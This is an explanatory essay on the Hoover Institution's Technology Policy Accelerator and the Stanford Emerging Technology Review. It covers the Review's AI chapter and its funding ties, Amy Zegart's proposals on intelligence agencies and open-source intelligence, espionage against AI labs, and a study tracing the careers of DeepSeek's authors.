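# The Hoover Institution on AI and national security: Condoleezza Rice, Amy Zegart and the Technology Policy Accelerator

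## Hoover's technology programme and the Stanford Emerging Technology Review

The Hoover Institution is a public policy research centre at Stanford University, with a second office in Washington. Herbert Hoover founded it in 1919, ten years before he became US president, to house documents on the First World War. It is part of Stanford but raises money under its own name. It leans to the right, and a reporter for Axios called it a "mainstream-conservative think tank" in *Stanford aims to help policy makers prepare for AI, robotics and more*. In recent years it has built up a programme on emerging technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI). The programme aims to teach American officials how the technology works and to keep the United States ahead in it.

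Condoleezza Rice has directed Hoover since 2020, and Guy Benson still introduced her as its director in November 2026 on Fox News Radio's *Dr. Condoleezza Rice One-On-One With Guy Benson* (2026). She was President George W. Bush's national security adviser from 2001 to 2005 and his secretary of state from 2005 to 2009. Two earlier jobs are also relevant to this work: she handled Soviet affairs on the National Security Council staff from 1989 to 1991, and she was Stanford's provost, in charge of its budget and academic affairs, from 1993 to 1999.

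Amy Zegart is a political scientist and a senior fellow at Hoover who studies American intelligence agencies. She earned her doctorate at Stanford, where she studied under Rice, and has served on the National Security Council staff. She became known for *Spying Blind* (2007), about the failures of the CIA and the FBI before the 11 September 2001 attacks. She and Rice have written one book together, *Political Risk* (2018), on how companies can prepare for political shocks.

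### The Technology Policy Accelerator

Hoover launched the Technology Policy Accelerator (TPA), its programme on emerging technology and geopolitics, on 16 June 2025, with Zegart as director. In remarks that evening, which Hoover has published, Rice traced the programme to a visit Senator Mark Warner had made to Stanford some years earlier. Hoover brought in scientists from across the campus to explain their work to him, and he asked how he was supposed to keep up when it was all changing so fast. Few of Hoover's fellows are scientists, but by Rice's account, Zegart then saw that Hoover could bring policymakers together with the computer scientists and bioengineers a fifteen-minute walk away.

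The launch was partly a formality, since Zegart had sent out the TPA's first newsletter earlier in the year and several of its projects are older than it is. One is Tech Track II, an annual meeting of defence officials, technology executives and academics. Rice took the name from the Cold War, when Americans and Soviets who had left government held "track two" talks on matters that serving officials could not easily discuss. She thinks Washington and Silicon Valley have similar trouble understanding each other. Other projects deal with biotechnology, space and the path from start-ups to the Pentagon. In its launch statement, the Hoover Institution also promised work on open-source intelligence, which is drawn from publicly or commercially available information.

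Much of the TPA's daily work is teaching. Its scholars brief officials, testify to Congress and run multi-day boot camps for congressional staff on AI, biotechnology and emerging technology in general. According to the Hoover Institution's page on the programme, its mission is to help leaders in government and business understand new technology so that they can "seize opportunities, mitigate risks, and advance American interests and values". The TPA therefore takes the American side in the competition between states, even when it is only explaining how a technology works.

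### How the review is made

The TPA's main product is the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (SETR), a primer on ten technologies for policymakers. Rice announced it on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. She said Hoover knew how to get ideas to policymakers but had nobody who could tell them what was going on in nanotechnology, while Stanford had people who could (*Hoover Institution announces creation of The Stanford Emerging Technology Review*, Stanford Daily, 2022).

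The first edition came out in November 2023. It ran to 157 pages and drew on 75 faculty members, according to The Stanford Daily's *Hoover Institution and School of Engineering launch emerging technology review* (2023). The review is meant to be annual, but the second edition came fifteen months later, in February 2025. The third followed in January 2026. Hoover produces the review with Stanford's School of Engineering and its Institute for Human-Centered AI. Its co-chairs are Rice, Zegart and Jennifer Widom, a computer scientist and the dean of engineering. The economist John Taylor, a Hoover fellow, was a fourth co-chair at the start, but the 2026 title page does not list him.

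Rice, Widom and Zegart describe how the review is produced in their foreword to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026). Tenured professors lead the work on each field and give seminars to other faculty and members of the review's advisory board. More than a dozen postdoctoral scholars and undergraduates interview faculty across the university and draft background material. Every chapter has the same four parts: the basics of the field, recent developments, a look "over the horizon", and the policy questions of the next few years. The 2026 edition covers ten fields: AI, biotechnology, cryptography and computer security, energy, materials science, neuroscience, quantum technologies, robotics, semiconductors and space. Eight of them have appeared in all three editions.

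The review also covers themes that cut across the fields, including "frontier bias", SETR's name for the mistaken assumption that only the most advanced technology in a field can be transformative. The co-chairs cite DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose language model startled Washington in early 2025 although American firms had more advanced computing resources. A policymaker who watches only the most powerful systems would miss a cheaper one that spreads faster.

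### A primer without recommendations

The review offers no specific policy recommendations, which its co-chairs say is deliberate. They write that Washington is "littered" with reports whose recommendations were forgotten or overtaken by events, while expert insight from leading research is scarce. They want the review to be a reference work that successive generations of policymakers can use, and they describe its mission as "informing, not advocating". Individual contributors are free to argue for policies elsewhere. According to the Hoover Institution, Rice repeated the point when she presented the third edition at the US Capitol on 28 January 2026, saying that the report "is not about policy recommendations".

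The AI chapter follows the rule well when it discusses regulation. It describes the conflict between state and federal regulation, and the contributors side with neither the advocates of state laws, who say states can test different policies, nor the critics, who say the differing laws hamper business between states. The contributors also take no side on export controls, presenting a choice among restraining rivals, speeding up innovation at home, and trying both.

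The Review is not neutral on research funding. In the foreword, the co-chairs write that only the federal government can make large and risky investments in basic research, meaning research into fundamental questions without a foreseeable commercial use. They regret that Congress dropped the increases it had promised in 2022, point to further cuts in current budget proposals, and write of the universities' part in innovation that "there is no plan B". They name no sum or bill, so they keep to the Review's rule, which excludes only *specific* recommendations. But the foreword clearly advocates more federal funding, and Stanford has a stake in this because research universities receive much of the money. The AI chapter takes a similar position, saying that the United States is "eating its seed corn" by letting so many young AI researchers leave for industry.

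Statements outside the report also lean, though more mildly, towards caution about regulation. Axios reported that Rice, at a press day in December 2023, warned against regulating too early and accepting limits that adversaries would not. The Hoover Institution's newsletter describes a SETR video on AI as carrying a related message, that policymakers must ensure regulation does not delay the technology's benefits.

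### Funding and outside interests

Several people close to the review have had a financial interest in the industries it covers, according to official biographies and company filings. Zegart sits on the board of Kratos Defense & Security Solutions, a military contractor, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Amy Zegart*. Kratos' *Notice of Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) lists her as a nominee for re-election that May. The TPA, which she directs, has a project to speed new technology from start-ups into the Defense Department. She is also on the boards of the Council on Foreign Relations and of the American Funds, a family of investment funds run by Capital Group.

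Rice's biography on the Stanford Emerging Technology Review site lists her as a board member of C3.ai, which sells AI software, but that entry is out of date. The company told shareholders in its 2026 proxy statement that she was not standing for re-election and would leave the board at the annual meeting in October. A year earlier she held 74,699 of the company's shares, according to FinancialReports' *C3.ai, Inc. — Director's Dealing 2025* (2025), a copy of a regulatory filing. She is also a founding partner of Rice, Hadley, Gates & Manuel, which advises large companies on strategy and on expansion into emerging markets.

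C3.ai has a second link to the review. Its founder and chief executive, Thomas Siebel, sits on SETR's advisory board, whose members attend the seminars behind the chapters, and C3 AI's *Board of Directors* also describes him as a director of the Hoover Institution. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review lists among its other advisers Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, the technology investor Mary Meeker, and Rice's business partner Robert Gates, a former defence secretary. None of this proves that anyone distorted a chapter, and a primer on technology could hardly do without people from the industry. But it does mean that Congress is learning about technology from people with a stake in it, and staff members who attend a boot camp should know that.

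The Hewlett Foundation has given the TPA $2.5 million for Tech Track II and a new Tech Futures Lab, where Zegart and Herbert Lin, SETR's editor in chief, will run war games and other exercises meant to anticipate technological surprises. When the Hoover Institution announced the grant, Zegart said that discussion of technology risk is too often driven by "fear, herd thinking, and evidence-free conjecture". It is less clear who funds SETR. The foreword and press release for the 2026 edition name no donors, and neither does the appeal for tax-deductible gifts that the Hoover Institution sends to readers who request a copy.

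### The 2026 chapter on AI

The Stanford computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Christopher Manning and the Stanford doctoral student Anka Reuel contributed to the chapter, which begins by defining basic terms. Most AI today is machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data rather than following hand-written rules. Engineers *train* a model by feeding it data and adjusting its *parameters*, the billions or trillions of internal numbers that determine its output. The most important parameters are called *weights*. Running the trained model is called *inference*, and the processing power needed for training and inference is called *compute*. A *foundation model* has learned from enough varied data to be used for many tasks. A *large language model* is a foundation model trained on text, and it writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. *Frontier AI* refers to the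 most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review uses GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to illustrate the scale of AI training. It cites estimates that the model was trained on about 10 trillion words, using some 25,000 specialised chips for about 100 days and as much electricity as 4,500 American homes use in a year.

Policymakers also need to know who has access to a model. The developer of a *closed* model keeps everything private and sells access. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can run or alter it, but withholds other parts, such as the training data. An *open-source* model comes with its data and code as well. The chapter's policy section departs from these definitions by calling DeepSeek's releases open-source, although the company published the models' weights but not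 their training data. The difference has some practical importance because outsiders can use an open-weight model freely without knowing what it was trained on.

Li, Manning and Reuel write in Stanford University's review that even the most advanced models fail in ways that are hard to predict and hard to fix, and that a repair for one case often does not carry over to the next. Models reproduce the biases in their training data and can leak personal information from it. Imperceptible changes to a picture of a stop sign can make a system read it as a yield sign. Models also *hallucinate*, producing plausible but false statements. When a Stanford professor asked one in September 2024 for ten of her publications, it returned five real ones and five inventions; she pointed out the errors, and it invented two more. Users add to the danger by trusting models too much. In one experiment, programmers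 who worked with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and believed it was more secure. But the contributors also note that AI-made fake video and audio did less damage in the 2024 US elections than many people had feared, and that cruder fakes were more common.

Their section on *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision, is the most sceptical in the chapter. Agents "face major limitations", they write, starting with memory. A model can handle only a limited number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) at once, and that was still too few for many tasks with several steps, especially those that ran over more than one session. Agents were also unreliable. They drifted from their original goal, repeated the same step endlessly, or used up their computing resources. Most could not easily exchange information with other agents or software, though a shared standard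 that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 had begun to help.

The policy section covers governance, jobs, military use, talent and copyright. It recounts that President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety and replaced it with one meant to remove barriers to innovation, while US states adopted their own rules. Colorado required developers and users of high-risk systems to prevent discrimination, Texas banned certain uses such as behavioural manipulation, and California required disclosure of training data. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some applications and sets requirements for high-risk systems and foundation models. The section also describes an international shift from safety towards innovation and adoption. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on risks, while the 2025 summit in France put more emphasis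 on innovation and adoption.

All of this is useful orientation for a newcomer, but it does not address whether there should be *pre-deployment review*, the testing of a model by government or outside experts before its release. That question has since become pressing in Washington. The contributors mention the British and American institutes set up after Bletchley, but they do not discuss what a government should do if a model fails such a review.

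### Whether a yearly primer can keep pace

The contributors wrote in September 2025, and the review covers changes up to that December. Their account of agents was reasonable at the time, but by late 2026 it no longer described the best systems. Agents could often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer, some worked in large teams, and AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. Jobs of that length require memory over many steps, which the contributors had found inadequate in agents. The contributors' warnings about reliability remain more accurate, because agents still fail in ways their developers do not foresee, and the methods for monitoring them are imperfect.

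Readers still took the passage as a verdict on the present. In March 2026 the host of The AI Breakdown, a technology podcast, subtitled an episode on the chapter "AI Agents Aren't Ready for Work Yet" (*Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026*, 2026). A congressional aide who opened the book that autumn, when it was still the current edition, could easily have taken the passage the same way.

John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford who advises the project, told the editors at the outset that an annual report would not be enough, so they added briefings, videos, podcasts and shorter articles between editions. The five articles that SETR's site lists for May to September 2026 cover materials science, neuroscience, semiconductors, quantum technology and cryptography. None covers AI, so the updates only partly answer Senator Warner's question about how to keep up. When Widom first discussed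 the project in Washington, about a third of the questions she got were on AI; by January 2026, she said, it seemed to be 95 per cent. The AI chapter is in the greatest demand and also goes out of date soonest. Its definitions and list of failure types will stay useful for years, so the editors could print those once and add a dated note on capabilities each quarter.

### Influence on Congress, and an alternative

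SETR's experts have briefed people in Congress, the White House, the Commerce and Defense Departments and the intelligence agencies. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, spoke at the Washington launch of the second edition. Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Dave McCormick, a Republican, spoke at the Washington launch of the third. McCormick said there that American leadership depended on the right choices about regulation, talent, immigration and funding for basic research, which is close to the co-chairs' view. In its accounts of these events, Hoover reports attendance and praise but does not name a bill, budget line or agency decision that changed because of SETR.

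The rule against recommendations makes such evidence hard to find, because one can compare a recommendation with the law that Congress later passes, but there is no similar record of a senator understanding a subject a little better. Hoover could still test whether its teaching works, for instance by questioning staff before and after a boot camp and again some months later.

Congress could also get advice from its own experts, as it once did. The Office of Technology Assessment advised members on science and technology from 1974 until 1995, when Congress stopped its funding without repealing the law that created it. On 19 November 2026 a coalition of policy groups and scholars of varying politics asked congressional leaders to revive the office, in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026). They argue that Congress must judge whether AI safety tests are reliable, or whether a company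 can evade an export control, but depends for its facts on the industry and executive agencies it is supposed to check. The letter does not mention universities, but its argument also applies to SETR, though less strongly, given Stanford's interest in research funding and the companies represented among SETR's advisers.

An office inside Congress could also respond to members' questions. The signatories want it to answer technical ones within weeks, which an annual book cannot do. Critics in the 1990s complained that the old office's studies arrived too late to be of use, so a revived one would have to work faster. The signatories acknowledge that the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service already do useful work in this area, but argue that neither has the culture or the mission for the job. A small staff in Washington would not have Stanford's laboratories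 next door, so it would probably need outside scientists of the kind SETR brings together. On 29 October 2026, five members of the House from both parties introduced a bill to reform the office. The coalition wants Congress to restart it with $20 million without waiting for that bill. In its last full year, the office received $48 million in today's money. The coalition sees a first chance to restart it when the current stopgap spending law expires in December.

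## Amy Zegart on intelligence agencies and AI

Outside SETR, Zegart does recommend policies, many of which concern the 18 American intelligence agencies. These proposals build on her *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms* (2022), a history of the agencies that also argues about how technology is affecting them. She had planned an undergraduate textbook, but cyberattacks and Edward Snowden's leaks changed the subject while she was writing. Shortly before publication, she told the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point that the agencies faced an "adapt-or-fail moment", much as they had on 11 September 2001.

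### What intelligence is for, and why it fails

According to Zegart, intelligence exists to give a country's leaders an advantage over its adversaries, and above all to warn those leaders of threats. In a video for the Hoover Institution, she calls preventing another Pearl Harbor the CIA's "number one mission". But Sue Gordon, the second-ranking official in American intelligence from 2017 to 2019, told Zegart that intelligence "steals presidents' decision space", meaning that it often brings them news of events they dislike and cannot control.

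Some intelligence failures start with confirmation bias, analysts' tendency to notice evidence that fits what they already believe. Zegart illustrates it with a case in which analysts overcame it. Those hunting Osama bin Laden had good reasons to assume that he was in the mountains, heavily guarded and apart from his family, but all three assumptions were wrong, and the analysts had to discard them to find him. Zegart studied the case partly because friends in the agencies complained that she wrote only about failures. She told the Combating Terrorism Center that the complaint was fair, but that failures become public while successes stay secret. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal about how the agencies fail, but they have little evidence for judging how often it happens.

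Other failures come from how agencies are organised. Maria Langan Riekhof and Herbert Lin write in a May 2026 TPA paper that before September 2001, legal and cultural barriers kept foreign-intelligence agencies and domestic law enforcement from sharing information in time. Zegart has spent much of her career studying why agencies adapt so slowly even to threats they know about. *Renovating U.S. Intelligence*, a review in the Cleveland Review of Books, highlights some reasons from her book's historical chapters: the United States dismantled its spy services between the world wars, later divided the work among many organisations, and has always had a tension between secrecy and democracy. The reviewer adds that pride in Cold War successes does not help with today's threats.

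### What voters and Congress know

When Zegart taught at UCLA, she polled her students and found that most of what they knew about intelligence came from spy entertainment. On the podcast *The Intersection* in October 2022, she said that the heavy viewers among them were much more likely to approve of techniques such as waterboarding, and that national polls gave the same result. The shows may not be the cause, since people who already favour harsh methods may enjoy them more. In McKinsey's *Author Talks*, she also says that only half of Americans knew that the National Security Agency makes and breaks codes. At least three-quarters either believed that it did things like interrogating terrorist detainees or did not know.

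Congress oversees the intelligence agencies, but few of its members have technical training. Zegart counted about two dozen engineers and more than 200 lawyers among them. She thinks a little reading is not enough to teach members what AI can and cannot do, which helps explain why Hoover puts so much work into boot camps.

### Five pressures from technology

The book's central claim is that technology is changing the agencies' work in five ways at once. More adversaries can threaten the country from far away, such as through computer networks. Threats also move faster, so the agencies must collect and analyse intelligence more quickly, and leaders must decide sooner. Analysts have more data than they can handle, and Zegart said the world's total was doubling about every two years. More people need intelligence, including voters, technology platforms and the operators of critical infrastructure,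 and many of them have no security clearance. Finally, the agencies have more competitors, because anyone can now gather, analyse and publish information. Zegart concludes that the United States is losing the dominance in intelligence that it had in the Cold War.

Zegart proposes handling the flood of data by dividing the work between machines and analysts. An algorithm can search satellite images for surface-to-air missile sites, since machines recognise patterns better than people do. That frees analysts to work out what Kim Jong Un intends, which she said machines could not do nearly as well as humans.

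Zegart wanted the Defense Department to start with more modest uses of AI, in logistics, maintenance and personnel paperwork, where it would save effort without provoking a dispute about autonomous weapons. In combat she wanted "productive friction", meaning a pause for legal and ethical thought. One of her worries came from a match of the board game Go, in which the program AlphaGo made a move so strange that, by Zegart's account, its opponent, the champion Lee Sedol, left the room for 15 minutes. Commentators said no human would have played it. Zegart imagined meeting such a move in a military crisis, when each side is trying to guess what the other will do. Even an analyst who understood Kim Jong Un perfectly would be of little help if an algorithm had chosen his move.

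### Private analysts and secret nuclear sites

The book's account of private nuclear trackers shows what outsiders can add and what they can get wrong. For decades only a few governments could photograph the world from space. The first successful American spy satellite, in 1960, followed 13 failed missions, and an aircraft had to catch its film in mid-air. By 2019, when Zegart wrote an earlier article on the subject for Defense One, *Today, Everyone's a Nuclear Spy*, commercial satellites could distinguish types of car on a road. She had found 17 major groups or individuals tracking illicit nuclear activity. The trackers included former weapons inspectors and a coin dealer in Tennessee who mapped North Korea from home.

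One of her cases began in 2015, when an Iranian opposition group tried to derail the nuclear deal with Iran by announcing that a company called Matiran was hiding a nuclear facility in the basement of its Tehran office. Within a week, a team under Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies had shown that the evidence was false. Satellite images showed no construction at the time the group alleged, and none of the ventilation systems or electrical substations found at known enrichment sites. A 3-D model showed that the space was too small for the machinery. Lewis found that the group's photograph of a lead door, offered as proof of radioactive material, came from a commercial Iranian website, and known Iranian sites did not use lead doors. The team also used social media and a location app to trace a man who had been inside the office. He said that Matiran, which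 made secure documents such as identity cards, regularly brought in foreign contractors, which a firm hiding a nuclear facility would be unlikely to do.

Satellites did only part of this work. In *Commercial Satellite Imagery*, his account of the case, Lewis notes that some satellites now carry radar and temperature sensors as well as cameras. But a picture from above shows little of a basement, and the copied photograph probably did more to discredit the story.

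Private analysts can also check a government's claims. In July 2020 Iran's Atomic Energy Organization released a picture of a fire-damaged building and called it an "industrial shed" under construction. Six days later, private analysts published overhead images that contradicted this description, as Zegart (2023) told advisers to the US energy secretary in *Understanding Nuclear Threats*. The building was a centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. Anyone can share findings like these, whereas a classified image may never reach an ally or even another agency.

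The weakness of outsiders' analysis is quality control, because their review is voluntary and informal, while agencies require formal review of their analysts' work. Amateurs have mistaken a livestock pen for an Indian nuclear test site and the round foundation of a hotel for the start of a nuclear facility. In 2011 a Georgetown professor and his students suggested that China was hiding thousands more warheads in tunnels than American officials had estimated. They were wrong, but their work led to congressional hearings, and officials had to spend time defending accurate estimates. A hostile government could cause the same trouble on purpose. Lewis needed a week to expose a copied photograph, which might be too long in a fast-moving crisis.

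Good work can also do harm by showing the other side what to hide. David Schmerler, from the same centre as Lewis, used objects in an official photograph to measure a North Korean nuclear device and locate the building it was in. North Korea took its next warhead picture in an empty room, though Defense One's article leaves open whether Schmerler's work was the reason. Zegart also fears that instant public fact-checking could make crises harder to settle. The Soviet Union knew that the United States was secretly arming Afghan rebels against it, but both governments pretended otherwise, and she thinks this pretence helped to prevent escalation. Nobody can test that, but a private analyst with satellite pictures would certainly make such a pretence harder to keep up. Her overall verdict in 2019 was still favourable, because she thought private trackers would make it much harder for states to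 hide a bomb programme.

### "Open Secrets" and a nineteenth agency

Zegart took the argument further in "Open Secrets", an essay in the magazine Foreign Affairs in early 2023. She wrote that much of a country's power now comes from data and technologies that are hard to see and often created and controlled by companies. Agencies used to watching armies and missiles will find these harder to understand. New technology is also making it harder to run human spies, according to *How Technology Is Disrupting the Intelligence World* (2023), a Foreign Affairs podcast episode about the essay.

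Zegart's main remedy is an agency devoted to open-source intelligence. She had pressed for one as a member of a task force on technology and intelligence at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Besides collecting public information, the agency would work continuously with outside groups such as Bellingcat, an investigative organisation that relies heavily on volunteers, and learn how they check their findings. Because the work would be unclassified, staff could try out new software quickly. The agency could also open offices in cities like Austin or Denver, where people with technical skills already live.

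Zegart acknowledges the objection that a nineteenth agency would add bureaucracy to a system that already struggles to coordinate eighteen, and says it made her reluctant. She responds that air power did not get enough attention until the Air Force became a separate service after the Second World War. The comparison supports her argument about money and status, since a separate agency would have its own budget to defend, but it is weaker evidence that a president would read the agency's reports. When the Combating Terrorism Center asked whether senior leaders were ready to rely on open sources, she replied that they needed education too and would have to become partners in reform.

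Others object that existing agencies already do this work. Zegart agrees that they have open-source projects but argues that "secret agencies will always favor secrets". Her argument is plausible because an organisation built around stolen information has little reason to promote what anyone can find. A cheaper first step would be to give the existing projects protected budgets and see whether their work reaches decision-makers.

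Her reply on privacy is the least developed. She would begin with foreign data, since collecting Americans' social media posts raises constitutional questions. She says access to more data requires public trust, which in turn requires oversight, but admits she has no good answer on how to obtain the data. Foreign and American posts sit on the same platforms, so an agency could not easily collect one without the other. On a Stanford Engineering podcast, Zegart called foreign access to so much of Americans' data a national security threat. A new American agency with large files would give foreign hackers another target, and Congress would need to set limits, before the agency opened, on what it could keep.

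### Technological surprise

By October 2026 Zegart was paying more attention to what the government might fail to see inside companies. That month she discussed the problem with Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who directs Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. According to *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power* (Morgan, 2026), a summary of their conversation, private companies increasingly hold the expertise in frontier technology, and the resulting blind spots could expose the United States to a technological "Pearl Harbor" from a rival such as China. They also discussed how agencies can keep up and why frontier models need independent testing.

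The phrase "Pearl Harbor" blurs the distinction between a surprise attack and a technological surprise. In the Hoover Institution paper, Langan Riekhof and Lin count Pearl Harbor as a surprise attack and list a new technological capability as a separate kind of surprise. A country can prepare for an attack with defences and a plan for the aftermath, but a rival's breakthrough may call for neither, and the first difficulty is noticing it.

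Zegart's recent work on spotting technological surprises is done through the TPA's Tech Futures Lab, which held its first retreat on 23 and 24 June 2026. Its organisers define a strategic technological surprise as a development that overturns core assumptions, alters a strategic field and demands a large response. Zegart's example was DeepSeek, whose progress Stanford computer scientists had seen coming for months. "Surprises are not surprises to everybody," she said, according to Stanford University's *New Stanford lab asks, what could catch us off guard?* (2026). She therefore wants to bring together people who watch different fields, since no single expert can follow them all. Both this plan and her proposed open-source agency depend on someone outside government already having the missing information.

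At the same event, Rice drew on her experience as national security adviser in September 2001. Agencies had picked up activity, she said, but "we didn't know what we were looking for". They also failed to share information, and nobody had a plan for the day after. Companies are building the most powerful tools, she added, and the government lacks the capacity even to test them, a difficulty she had not faced before. The lab planned to hold crisis exercises for technology executives later in 2026, similar to those that officials have long used.

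Zegart's older advice on talent still applies to intelligence agencies. She told the Combating Terrorism Center that the agencies should stop expecting technologists to serve for life and let them move in and out of government. They could also give first-year doctoral students hard government problems to work on, before a company's equipment in the laboratory determines their dissertation topics.

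### What agencies have done with AI since 2022

Before her book came out, Zegart complained that "fast" meant a decade at the Pentagon, a year to venture capitalists and a month in Silicon Valley. She saw little sign that the government was adopting AI quickly enough. More than four years later, the White House was still trying to fix this. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 committed the government to giving national security staff the most capable models "without delay". The memorandum supports her complaint, but it does not show which models analysts now have. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, likewise describes the *potential* of frontier models to analyse intelligence at great speed and scale.

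Her division of labour between machines and people has aged less well. She described it before ChatGPT, when AI in intelligence mostly meant sorting images and signals. Today's language models can read everything a leader has said in public and argue for several explanations of it, so they can help analyse intent, a task she reserved for people. They still cannot report a decision that the leader has not yet made or has not written down anywhere, and human analysts have the same problem. Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, argues that limits in the data and in how AI reasons will keep even the best systems from ending intelligence surprises. If Brenner is right, AI will improve the breadth and speed of the agencies' work more than their ability to predict events.

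### Spying on AI laboratories

Zegart's claim that technology companies would need intelligence looks much stronger in 2026, because the companies have become targets of espionage. On 21 July, the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on threats 25 years after the September 2001 attacks (*Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing*, 2026). Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, told members that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier AI companies (*Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, Defense One, 2026). H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser and Hoover fellow, said that American counterintelligence had "lagged way behind", partly because counterterrorism drew resources away from tracking China's efforts inside American firms after 2001.

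Spying on AI companies takes several forms, which require different defences. An employee can steal secrets. A former CIA officer told senators in April about a Google engineer who stole AI technology for China and used it to build a company, according to Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’*. Background checks and limits on internal access can help prevent such theft. In *distillation*, a developer sends an American model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer can do this through ordinary customer accounts, so the company has to spot suspicious use. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all reported such campaigns, according to the America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*.

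In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused entities mainly in China of extracting American models on an industrial scale. But he also said the copies lacked the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The companies have a commercial interest in presenting rivals as thieves, and the America First Policy Institute campaigns for tougher policy on China, so their estimates of the damage deserve some caution.

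The White House has told national security agencies to help protect advanced AI from foreign threats. By July, however, it had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it ordered for quantum research, according to Defense One. Zegart's point about customers without clearances applies here, because an agency that learns of a plot against an AI company must be able to warn the company's security staff in a form they are allowed to read.

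## Competition with China: talent, research funding and the DeepSeek study

Rice and Zegart attribute China's progress in AI partly to theft from American laboratories, but more to China's own scientists and their funding. In their view, the United States became the leading technological power by attracting talent from around the world and paying for research that had no obvious use. They fear that the country is now losing ground on both while China copies the method.

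### Knowledge and national power

In their foreword to Stanford University's 2026 review, co-chairs Rice, Zegart and Jennifer Widom write that it matters whether democracies or autocracies lead the world in innovation. They think research depends on scientists being free to criticise governments, admit failures, publish openly and work with foreigners. But they also report that Chinese contributions to 82 leading science journals have overtaken American ones, which is hard to reconcile with this argument. They date the change to 2024, although the article they cite appeared in May 2023. Freedom may still matter most for the boldest work, but they do not explain how an autocracy has done so well without it.

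Zegart wrote about the sources of national power in "The Crumbling Foundations of American Strength", a 2024 essay in Foreign Affairs. The co-chairs cite it for their claim that knowledge is power and "starts with talent". States once drew their power mainly from things like territory, population and armies. Zegart now adds data, technology and the knowledge in people's heads, which she calls "the ultimate portable weapon" because people carry it with them wherever they go.

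She sees the competition as broader than AI. On the talk show *GoodFellows* (Hoover Institution, 2025), she called AI the critical enabling technology in the near term, but pointed out that it relies on semiconductors, which rely on materials science. She picked biotechnology as the field that people would later regret neglecting.

### Tracing DeepSeek's authors

When DeepSeek's R1 model caused alarm in January 2025, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, lost about $600 billion in market value in a day. The usual story was that DeepSeek had succeeded with young, inexperienced staff. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Zegart and Emerson Johnston, then a master's student at Stanford, tried to find out who these people were.

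They started with the 223 names on DeepSeek's five main research papers. They looked up each name in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research that links authors to the institutions on their publications, and used scripts to sort those institutions by date. This gave them a rough career path for each person. OpenAlex had profiles for 211 of the authors and institutions for 201.

Of those 201 people, 111 had only ever had Chinese affiliations, 86 had both Chinese and foreign ones, and four had none in China. Forty-nine had been at an American institution, 31 of them for one year. Nine had stayed for five years or more, and only three of them still had an American affiliation. By 2025, 171 of the 201 were at Chinese institutions and 15 at American ones.

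Zegart and Johnston conclude that American universities train researchers who then take their skills to China, and that China can produce first-rate researchers without American help. They want the United States to compete much harder to attract and keep foreign talent, and to improve science and mathematics teaching in its schools. They do not propose specific changes to visa rules.

In June 2026 they published an update that adds the papers on two newer models, V3.2 and V4. The Hoover Institution summarises the update on its website.

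| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

Johnston and Zegart now distinguish two problems for American policy: researchers who train in the United States and leave, and researchers who never come. The number who never come has grown, but their share fell slightly, while the share with American experience rose. These shares are less certain than before because the number of authors without a known institution rose from 22 to 85. In September 2026 they followed this with the Hoover Institution's *The 2026 US Talent Report*, which covers American science and engineering as a whole. In it they warn that the country's advantages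 over China are narrowing rapidly.

### What author lists can show

The broad finding, that a workforce trained mostly in China built a model close to the best American ones, would hold even if the data contained large errors. The finding about retention is much weaker, because everyone in the sample had worked on a Chinese company's models. A student from Beijing who took a doctorate at Stanford and then joined OpenAI would not appear in it. Measuring how many people the United States keeps would require starting with everyone who came to study and tracking where they went.

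OpenAlex's data also seems to mix up people who share a name. The study's list of American institutions includes Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre and the drug company Pfizer, which are unlikely to employ people who build language models. It also includes ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers, and Creative Commons, which writes copyright licences. Zegart and Johnston describe Wenfeng Liang as one of the people who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but DeepSeek's founder, who has that name, built his career in China.

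Mistakes of this kind credit authors with foreign careers they never had, so the true share who never left China could be higher than 55 per cent. But OpenAlex tracks publications rather than degrees, so an author who took a master's degree abroad without publishing anything there would wrongly count as never having left. The published figures don't show which error is larger.

The update gives another reason for caution. In 2025, 31 people had signed all five DeepSeek papers, and in 2026, 31 had signed all seven. Anyone who signed all seven also signed the first five, so these should be the same 31 people. Yet 14 of them had only Chinese affiliations on record in 2025, and only ten did in 2026. Four of them may have acquired a foreign affiliation within a year while still writing papers for DeepSeek, but more likely OpenAlex changed its records.

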